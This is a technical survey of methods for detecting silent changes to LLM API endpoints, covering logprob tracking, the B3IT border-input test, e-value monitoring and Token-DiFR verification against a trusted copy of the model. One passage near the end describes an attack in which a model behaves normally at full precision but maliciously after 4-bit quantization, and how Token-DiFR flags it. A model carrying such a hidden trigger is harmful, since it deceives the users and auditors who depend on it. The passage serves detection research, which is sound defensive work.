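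Suppose one token has logprobs of −0.50, −0.52 and −0.48 in the first period and −0.60, −0.62 and −0.58 in the second. The averages differ by 0.10. Of the 20 ways to divide six values into two groups of three, only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 10%. With ten replies in each period and still no overlap between the periods' values, the p-value would be about 1 in 92,000. The averages correspond to probabilities of about 61% and 55%. An auditor who saw only sampled tokens would need about 1,100 replies from each period to detect that difference 80% of the time.

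The permutation test assumes that replies from the two periods are interchangeable if the provider has changed nothing. Daily variation in traffic can violate this assumption. If one set of replies comes from a busy afternoon and the other from a quiet night, different batch sizes could shift the averages without any change by the provider.

### Small changes to the weights

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure sensitivity. It makes 58 slightly altered copies of a model. Some copies are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

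They also imitated the noise of a shared server. Before each run of the vLLM engine, they shuffled 16 test prompts together with 48 prompts from real chatbot conversations, repeating this until they had 10,000 replies to each test prompt. The test prompts ranged from about 1.5 tokens (the prompt "x") to 33, but using the longest instead of the shortest improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

One study compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from the original model and ten from the variant.

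| Method | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy. The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices for one new reply per prompt each hour, so the ten new replies for a test take ten hours to collect.

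Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It reached an AUC of at least 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were removed, while the algebra test needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed 50%. All three methods had difficulty with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. LoRA changes a model less at each step. For the smallest Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

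These experiments kept the GPU, engine and numerical precision fixed. Every run also contained 64 prompts, so the load was steadier than on a real server. The AUC of 0.915 therefore measures how well the method separates altered weights from batching noise on one stack. It can't be used to estimate how often the method would mistake a new GPU for a fine-tuned model.

### The cost of testing every hour

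An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms on a single endpoint that never changed. Tests an hour apart share most of their replies, so many of these alarms would come in clusters, but someone would still have to investigate each cluster.

Lowering the p-value threshold reduces false alarms, but the sample size limits how low a useful threshold can be. With ten replies in each period, an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below about 1 in 92,000. Limiting 189 endpoints to one false alarm a year in total would require a threshold of about 1 in 1.7 million. Larger samples allow smaller p-values, but the auditor then has to run millions of shuffles for each test.

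Chauvin and colleagues used a different rule for live endpoints. Each hour, they calculated $S$ between the latest 24 hourly replies and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values. Each window covers a full day, so the comparison balances out the daily traffic cycle, but not the difference between weekdays and weekends.

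The threshold of 12 standard deviations is a cautious rule of thumb, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. Noise would practically never reach it if $S$ were normally distributed, but $S$ cannot be negative and successive values share most of their data, so a normal distribution gives a poor estimate of that rate.

The floor of 1.0 makes monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To exceed it, the listed tokens' average logprobs must shift by more than 1 nat on average, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. The floor is about 16 times the median shift between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured, so a new GPU alone or a single step of fine-tuning would probably stay below it in most cases. A hardware change could still exceed it if the provider changed the engine or precision at the same time. Gradual changes are also easy to miss.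 If a provider moves an endpoint to new servers over two weeks, each day's replies differ only slightly from the previous day's.

*E-values* offer a way to test repeatedly with a known error rate. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to calculate it from a p-value is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50, while a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. The monitor multiplies the e-values as they arrive. If nothing has changed and each new p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests are run. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes this property and an extension, the e-detector, for changes that begin at an unknown time.

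*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a black-box system that uses e-values. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compares the first tokens with those in a baseline sample. In controlled tests, it flagged a new model, a switch from vLLM to another engine and a switch from BF16 to 8-bit weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms in these tests.

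Because every check uses the same baseline, an unusual baseline can lower all the later p-values. Multiplying the e-values from these checks would then count the same chance deviation many times. E-values also can't prevent alarms when an endpoint's output really keeps shifting. In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for Kimi-K2-0905 triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Leshin and colleagues note that routing requests among different machines can make an endpoint permanently unstable.

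### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
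| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. The differences between providers are also uncertain because most counts are small.

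Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect these models to be especially stable, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so most of the changes would have occurred there even if every endpoint were equally likely to change. The rate still seems higher for open-weight models, though. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, those endpoints averaged about 0.3 changes each per year, and the others about 1.1.

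No provider confirmed a change. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details. They therefore don't know how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, or how many real changes they missed.

At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause. On Chutes's endpoint for DeepHermes 3, a variant of Llama 3, the names of the listed tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues think this came from a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

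### Border inputs and low temperatures

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. B3IT makes up for this by looking for border inputs, where a small change in the logits can change the text. Chauvin and colleagues calculate how much information one reply carries about a small change in the weights. Let $h$ be the direction of the change, $J_z$ the matrix that describes how each logit responds to each weight, and $p$ the token probabilities at temperature $T$. The signal-to-noise ratio is given by

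$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

The product $J_zh$ is the resulting change in the logits. The rest of the formula measures how much this change varies across the tokens the model is likely to pick. If every logit rises by the same amount, the ratio is zero, because the probabilities don't change.

With only two plausible tokens, the formula becomes $a^2p(1-p)/T^2$, where $p$ is the probability of one token and $a$ is the rate at which the change in the weights moves the gap between the logits. With $a=1$, an exact tie and a gap of 0.1 give these values:

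| Temperature | SNR² for an exact tie | SNR² for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | Practically 0 |

Lowering the temperature magnifies any difference between the tokens' logits. Two tied tokens stay equally likely at every temperature, so at a low temperature even a tiny shift in their logits has a large effect. But if one token leads by 0.1, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls, and a tiny shift no longer changes the reply. Near-ties are useful at moderately low temperatures but not near zero.

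The best possible test needs a number of replies inversely proportional to SNR². Suppose the auditor knows that two tokens were exactly tied, and one then gains 0.063 nats (the median shift between GPUs) on the other. Detecting this shift 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 6,200 replies at temperature 1 but about 60 at temperature 0.1. The calculation is the same whether the shift comes from new weights or a new GPU.

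### Finding and checking border inputs

B3IT sends thousands of single-token prompts to the endpoint at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws reveal the tie 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two draws. Both searches need nearly the same number of requests, because the one with two draws has to try more prompts. If 1% of prompts are border inputs (prompts with such a tie), finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two draws per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four.

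After collecting reference replies to each border input, the simplest check compares the sets of tokens seen before and after. It reports a change if a token appears in one set but not the other. This works well when a tie collapses and the endpoint starts giving only one of the tokens. But a small sample can also miss a token by chance. With $k$ equally likely tokens, $n_1$ reference replies and $n_2$ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

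$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

For two tokens, 50 reference replies and three new replies, the first term is negligible and the second is $2\times(1/2)^3=0.25$. An unchanged endpoint therefore fails on one prompt about a quarter of the time, because all three new replies happen to be the same. If the auditor checked five prompts and reported a change after any failure, the false-alarm rate would be 76%.

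In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore use a more gradual measure, the total variation distance, and average it over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If the reference is evenly split between two tokens, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives 0.17. After a complete collapse, the distance is always 0.5. The average over five such prompts reaches 0.5 for an unchanged endpoint only if all five give three identical replies, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. This is a great improvement, but hourly checks would still produce about nine false alarms a year.

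Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using an extended version of TinyChange and simulated traffic. Of the 20,000 prompts tried on each model, between 105 and 1,182 were border inputs. With five prompts and three new replies to each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

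B3IT costs more than logprob tracking mainly because it collects more replies. It collects 15 new replies an hour for $2.20 a year, while logprob tracking collects one an hour for $0.14. Collecting ten new sets of logprobs an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### Border inputs on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that have to write some reasoning before they answer. For those endpoints, they used the first word of the reasoning. They could not do this for two OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock, which hides the reasoning from customers.

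In an earlier set of 93 endpoints, they found at least one border input on 53 and monitored those 53 for 23 days. Every day, they collected three replies to each of up to five prompts. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule prevents one unlucky check from counting as a change, but it also excludes changes near the beginning or end of the 23 days. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

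Monitoring detected changes on eight of the 53 endpoints, which corresponds to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This rate is higher than the 0.86 found with logprob tracking, but the endpoints, dates and detection rules were all different.

One of the eight has a confirmed cause. According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29, 2026. It described this and another redirect as "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior", although the new model is twice the size. B3IT had therefore detected a real change of model, which a customer could also have learned about from the changelog.

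The evidence for two other changes is weaker. Both affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, one at Hyperbolic and one at Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have done something similar.

### Changes that are easy to miss

Neither method would detect a change that affects only later tokens, such as a presence penalty. A provider could also shorten replies during busy periods by making the end-of-reply token more likely, which might leave the first token unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare.

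Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, the average logprob moves by only 16% of the difference between faulty and healthy servers, so that difference would have to exceed 6 nats to pass the 1.0 floor. A B3IT check of 15 replies would contain two or three from the faulty server, probably too few to raise the average distance above 0.5.

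Providers can also obstruct monitoring, deliberately or not. A provider that recognized the test prompts could keep sending them to the old model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests more expensive. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

### Rounding, serving noise and ties

In exact arithmetic, two logits would almost never be equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to limited numerical precision and serving noise. Rounding to BF16 can easily make two slightly different logits equal. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16 logits. They did this by finding a constant that turned the returned logprobs back into values that BF16 can represent. They found that Gemini 2.0 uses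 FP32, in which accidental ties are much rarer. The B3IT survey still found border inputs on several Gemini 2.0 endpoints, so serving noise probably causes many of them.

Greedy decoding usually breaks exact ties by a fixed rule, so without noise even a perfect tie would give the same token every time. Noise from changes in batching can put sometimes one token ahead and sometimes the other, which makes the reply vary.

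This may also explain a jump in the survey's results at a temperature of exactly zero. As the temperature approached zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input settled toward a limit, but many endpoints departed from this pattern at zero. Chauvin describes the jump as unexplained in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. The software may sample randomly between tied tokens at any temperature above zero but apply the fixed rule at zero.

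The same model can have very different border inputs at different providers. Anthropic's endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 50 in fewer than 5,000 requests, while Amazon Bedrock's had none in nearly 15,000. Across the survey, a border input on one provider's endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, compared with 1.07 times for a different model. If 1% of other prompts are border inputs at the second provider, only about 2.4% of the first provider's border inputs are also border inputs there. Three draws miss some ties, so even an unchanged endpoint would not reproduce its whole list, but this can't explain such a low figure.

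Moving an endpoint to different hardware would likely break many of its ties, even if the weights stayed the same. The survey probably exaggerates the effect of hardware alone, because providers also differ in precision, templates and hidden prompts. But a shift of one BF16 step (0.125) is enough to break an exact tie, and the median shift between GPUs is already half that. B3IT would therefore often report a hardware move as a change.

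Deterministic serving would have an even stronger effect. If a provider adopted batch-invariant kernels on a uniform set of machines, every prompt would give the same first token each time at temperature zero. All the existing border inputs would stop varying at once, as they might after a change to the weights, and a new search would find none. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a more selective fix that could do the same, by verifying only the decoding steps where the top tokens are nearly tied, which are the ones that B3IT relies on. An auditor could search again at a temperature slightly above zero, where sampling would restore some of the variation. Logprob tracking would become easier, because any difference in the logprobs would indicate a change in the model, stack or configuration.

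B3IT needs new border inputs after a real change, even one that leaves the provider's software the same, because the old inputs may no longer produce ties. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same fixed prompts for every endpoint, but their method needs many more requests. Their system still reacts to hardware changes. In December 2025, it raised an alarm about a Parasail endpoint, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

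B3IT, like logprob tracking, cannot distinguish a change in the serving stack from a change of model. Chauvin and colleagues recommend investigating in more detail when logprob tracking raises an alarm. An auditor who considers hardware changes benign needs a different threshold or test.

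## Comparing tokens with a trusted copy of the model

Logprob tracking and B3IT have to estimate an endpoint's token probabilities from repeated requests, but an auditor who has the weights and the sampling seed can predict the token itself. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this idea in a method called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The auditor repeats the provider's calculation on a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each returned token is from the expected one.

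### Replaying the random draws

The method relies on Gumbel-max sampling, in which the seed fixes the noise added to each logit. For each candidate token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the software draws a number $u_v$ evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise $g_v$:

$$g_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v),\qquad \text{token}=\arg\max_v\,(z_v+Tg_v)$$

This rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. It is equivalent to a race in which every token has a random finishing time and the first to finish wins. A token with twice the probability of another takes half as long on average and wins twice as often.

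The verifier sends a request with a seed, which vLLM accepts as an ordinary parameter, and receives the reply. It then runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model in a single forward pass. Because the text already exists, the model can process every position at once, as in prefill, which takes much less computing time than generating the reply again. If the provider logs its seeds, a verifier can also check any past request this way.

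At each position, the verifier computes its logits from the tokens that the provider returned. A disagreement at token 50 therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison at token 51, whereas it would if the two replies were generated separately.

The verifier applies the agreed temperature and truncation, adds the noise and scores the returned token $c$:

$$\text{score}=\max_v\,(z_v+Tg_v)-(z_c+Tg_c)$$

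If the verifier would have picked the same token, the score is zero. Otherwise, it is the distance by which the returned token lost.

### One position with three candidates

The following numbers are invented. The text so far is "The cat sat on the", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.20 for "mat", 0.75 for "sofa" and 0.40 for "floor". Each cell shows the logit, then the logit plus the noise.

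| System | mat | sofa | floor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 5.00 → 5.20 | 4.40 → 5.15 | 3.60 → 4.00 | mat |
| Honest provider on another GPU | 4.97 → 5.17 | 4.44 → 5.19 | 3.61 → 4.01 | sofa |
| Provider with 4-bit weights | 4.50 → 4.70 | 4.00 → 4.75 | 4.50 → 4.90 | floor |

The honest provider returns "sofa" because rounding changed the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. In the verifier's calculation, "sofa" scored only 5.20 − 5.15 = 0.05 below the top token. The second provider returns "floor", which scored 5.20 − 4.00 = 1.20 below the top token.

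Without the seed, neither reply would look suspicious. The verifier's model gives "floor" a probability of 14%, so an honest provider would sometimes return it. But the seed determines the sampling noise, and with that noise an honest provider should not have returned "floor" here.

Small numerical differences can only produce small scores. The provider returned $c$ because $c$ had the largest sum on its own system, so the score cannot exceed the amount by which the gap between two logits differs across the two systems. In the example, the gap between "mat" and "sofa" is 0.60 for the verifier and 0.53 for the honest provider. The difference is 0.07, so a score of 0.05 is possible but a score of 1.20 is not.

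Truncation creates exceptions because a token near the top-p cutoff may be on one system's list but not the other's. If the returned token is missing from the verifier's list, its score is infinite. If the provider's list lacks the token that the verifier would have chosen, the score can be large even though the logits barely differ. Cases like these probably explain why about one token in 10,000 scored nearly 2 in honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

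### From scores to a verdict

Karvonen and colleagues clip extreme scores. They take a high percentile of the scores from honest runs, usually the 99.9th, and replace anything larger, including infinite scores, with that value. They then average the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and compare the result with the averages from honest batches. A suitable clipping point could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

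For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 99.9th percentile was about 0.13, so the 1.20 in the example would count as 0.13. Capping values this way barely weakens the method, because quantization produces many disagreements. In 300 tokens, a provider using 4-bit weights disagreed with the verifier about 24 times, compared with about three times for an honest provider.

The experiments covered this model, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. For each configuration, the researchers generated replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts. The reference configuration used vLLM on one H200 GPU, with BF16 precision, a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. Four "correct-but-noisy" configurations kept these settings but changed the equipment:

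- four H200s with tensor parallelism
- one A100
- four A100s with tensor parallelism
- one H200 running HuggingFace's Transformers library in place of vLLM

The researchers tested four misconfigurations on a single H200, each with one setting changed: an 8-bit key-value cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1, and the wrong seed. They also simulated a sampling bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32, ignoring their probabilities.

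For the two smaller models, about 99% of tokens matched in every honest configuration, whether the provider used A100s, H200s, four GPUs or the HuggingFace library. Even with identical equipment the figure was below 100%, partly because the provider generates tokens one at a time while the verifier processes them together, which Cankaya found has a small effect on rounding. With the wrong seed, which gives the two sides unrelated random numbers, 76% to 79% of tokens still matched, because at most positions one token leads by so much that the noise rarely changes the choice.

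For these models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 were enough to detect an 8-bit cache. Token-DiFR could also detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens. The two-sample tests that Zhu and colleagues compared mostly failed to detect 8-bit weights with 100 replies.

The paper's main result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also report a stricter AUC that covers only false-alarm rates of at most 1%. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures. The table gives the full AUC and then the stricter one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

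| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978; 0.792 | 0.832; 0.537 | 0.528; 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999; 0.977 | 0.922; 0.587 | 0.556; 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.979; 0.718 | 0.624; 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.998; 0.930 | 0.702; 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.769; 0.498 |

An auditor who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore plan on about 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights and up to 10,000 for an 8-bit cache with this model. Even 10,000 tokens is only about 20 replies of the length used in the experiments. However, the verdict applies to the whole batch, and the auditor usually can't tell whether a particular short reply came from the right model.

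### Matched and mismatched hardware

When the verifier uses the same GPU type, number of GPUs and engine as the provider, Token-DiFR detects all the misconfigurations in all three models with a few thousand tokens. A verifier who doesn't know the provider's equipment has to accept scores from several honest setups. This made almost no difference for the two smaller models, but a large one for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

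| Provider's setup | Matching tokens | Score exceeded by 1 token in 100 | Score exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (same as verifier) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| vLLM, four A100s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| HuggingFace, one H200 | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.52 | 1.80 |
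| 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 4.27 | 6.70 |

A temperature of 1.1 produces lower scores than moving the model to an A100, so a verifier that accepts A100s cannot detect it. The scores are small because the provider maximizes $z_v+1.1g_v$ and the verifier maximizes $z_v+g_v$, so the score cannot exceed a tenth of the difference between two tokens' noise. That difference is rarely more than 5, so the score is rarely more than 0.5. If the verifier has the same H200 setup, honest scores are almost all zero, so even these small scores are easy to see.

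The bug that picked from the top two tokens also went undetected in the mixed pool, but for a different reason. It produces a few large scores among thousands of zeros, and clipping reduces the large ones. Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged what was left, which detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such averages together because each works best for a different kind of fault.

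Cross-entropy, the average negative logprob that the verifier's model assigns to the returned tokens, is a useful additional check. It needs no seed, and it detected both the temperature change and the top-two bug in the mixed pool, because each makes unlikely tokens more common. However, it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantization, and it is easier to fool, because a provider can adjust an altered model's sampling until its cross-entropy matches the reference.

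All the misconfigured runs used the same H200 setup as the verifier. Cankaya found that rounding differences from separate causes roughly add up, so these runs were probably the hardest to detect. An A100 with an 8-bit cache would probably score higher than either a correctly configured A100 or an H200 with an 8-bit cache.

### The excluded HuggingFace runs

The "mixed pool" for Qwen3-30B-A3B contained only vLLM runs. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main analysis because the scores were of the same order as those from an 8-bit cache, which they considered too large to accept as noise. In the table, the HuggingFace scores were larger than those from 4-bit weights. The researchers don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or some software detail caused this. A router that sends tokens to different experts after a rounding difference could produce such scores.

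Excluding the HuggingFace runs lets Token-DiFR detect an 8-bit cache, but a provider that honestly serves the BF16 weights through HuggingFace's library will then fail the test. Including the runs lets that provider pass but makes an 8-bit cache hard to distinguish from honest serving. The verifier can detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds in either case.

More data can't settle which pool is right. Karvonen and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who may reasonably say that an engine with such different output is not serving the same model in any useful sense. But the size of the scores alone does not justify their own choice of pool. They kept the single-A100 runs, although the largest scores from those runs also exceeded those from the 8-bit cache. The cache changed more tokens (about 4%, against 3% on the A100), which is probably why the clipped average could still distinguish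 it from the A100 runs.

The exclusion may matter little in practice, because Transformers is mainly a research library and most commercial providers use faster engines. But the same choice would arise with SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, which the study did not include. Wimbauer and colleagues' World Cup question shows that a different stack can have a large effect even on a model without mixture-of-experts layers.

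*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) applied Token-DiFR to an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization to four bits. With a full-precision reference, the test flagged clean 4-bit models as well as malicious ones. When calibrated on clean models at the same 4-bit precision, it flagged every malicious model and no clean one, across three base models and two 4-bit formats. If a provider openly sells a 4-bit version, the trusted copy should therefore be 4-bit too. If the provider advertises BF16, the test is right to flag even a clean 4-bit model, because the model is not running at the advertised precision.

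### Auditing without a seed

At temperature zero there is no noise to reproduce, so the verifier checks whether each returned token has the highest logit and, if not, how far its logit is below the highest. This version needs no cooperation from the provider and works on any open-weight model today.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this method in November 2025 on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model themselves in four configurations (BF16, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights) to get a typical score for each. They then sent each company the same 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 returned tokens per company against the BF16 copy.

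| Provider | Result |
|---|---|
| Groq | Between BF16 and the 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised near-BF16 service |
| Silicon Flow | Close to 8-bit weights, as advertised |
| Cerebras | Further from BF16; used an older Llama chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Further from BF16; used an older Llama chat template and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | Further from BF16; no explanation offered |

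The older template probably accounts for much of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with a matching template, so the two providers' scores don't show whether the weights or precision also differed. They treat high scores as evidence of a different specification and draw no conclusion about quality.

The Python package *token-difr* lets customers run a similar audit without a GPU. It sends prompts to a provider through OpenRouter, then passes the replies to a second company, Fireworks, which returns the probability of each token. An audit of 100 prompts with up to 200 tokens each typically costs less than $0.02, and the match rate varies by about 0.1 percentage points between runs.

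Systematic differences between honest services are much larger than that small variation between repeated runs of one comparison. According to the package's documentation, serving 8-bit instead of BF16 weights typically lowers the match rate by 1 to 3 points. Converting the reply's text back into tokens can have the same effect, because the tokenizer may split a word into different tokens from the ones the model generated. A different system prompt lowers the rate by 5 to 20 points, and a different model by 20 or more. The documentation therefore gives no passing score for all cases and suggests comparing several providers of the same model first.

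The reference, Fireworks, can also change. It had the highest rate of suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' survey. If every provider's match rate falls on the same day, the reference has probably changed. The documentation suggests checking Fireworks against the developer's own API or replies saved from a local copy.

A greedy audit covers only greedy requests. A provider could serve those correctly and use a cheaper model for the rest, so checking normal traffic requires the sampling seeds.

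### What the verifier has to know

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights. Customers can use it for open-weight models, but only the developer of a closed model can use it to check that model's servers. (The same paper's second method, which compares compressed internal values, needs the weights and the provider's help as well.)

The verifier must also know how the provider turns a seed into tokens. vLLM's code for this is public and only a few dozen lines long. HuggingFace's library samples differently. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a single random number and returns the token whose interval contains it. The same seed would therefore give different tokens from the same logits in the two libraries, so Karvonen and colleagues had to reproduce vLLM's sampler inside HuggingFace to compare them. For interval sampling, they propose a score based on how far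 the random number lies from the returned token's interval. *token-difr* works only at temperature zero because providers have not agreed on a standard way to use seeds.

Speculative decoding, which many providers use to speed up generation, is a harder case. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the standard version, if the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the token when $uq\le p$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. This reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly, but for a given seed it does not give the token that Gumbel-max would have picked. A verifier that assumes Gumbel-max would therefore flag an honest provider, much as if the seed were wrong.

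Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, which their version of vLLM did not support. They outline a solution in which the provider records whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token that follows a fully accepted draft. The verifier would then run the draft model and the main model and check each token by the rule for its type. Other forms of speculative decoding would need their own rules and records.

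Some newer designs may avoid the problem. In *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, Zeng and Zanette (2026) generate the Gumbel noise before drafting, from the request's seed and each token's position, and use it to guess which drafts the large model will accept. The large model then chooses each token with the same noise, so the text is identical to what ordinary Gumbel-max sampling would produce. The paper is about speed and doesn't discuss verification, but a verifier who knew how the provider generated the noise could, in principle, ignore the drafts and apply the usual test. This holds for the version that drafts a branching tree of continuations. Another version, which prepares the next round's drafts in advance, keeps the standard acceptance rule, so a verifier would still need the provider's records.

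## Allowing for many honest configurations

Token-DiFR requires either that the provider use greedy decoding or that the auditor share the provider's seed and know how it samples. Most customers have only ordinary sampled text from an endpoint whose settings the provider has not published. If an auditor compares that text with a single reference, a mismatch could mean that the provider is serving the wrong model or only that it chose different settings. The auditor can either accept many configurations or make the reference match the endpoint's conditions more closely.

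### A null hypothesis with many members

Let $C$ be the set of configurations that the auditor accepts as honest. It can include differences in hardware as well as in settings. Let $P_c(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the claimed model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ under configuration $c$, and let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the endpoint. The *composite null* hypothesis is that

$$\text{for some } c\in C,\quad Q(y\mid x)=P_c(y\mid x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y$$

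An endpoint is therefore honest if at least one configuration in $C$ explains its replies. To have a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test must flag honest endpoints at most 5% of the time under every configuration in $C$. Gao and colleagues accepted both FP32 and FP16 weights, so their $C$ had two members.

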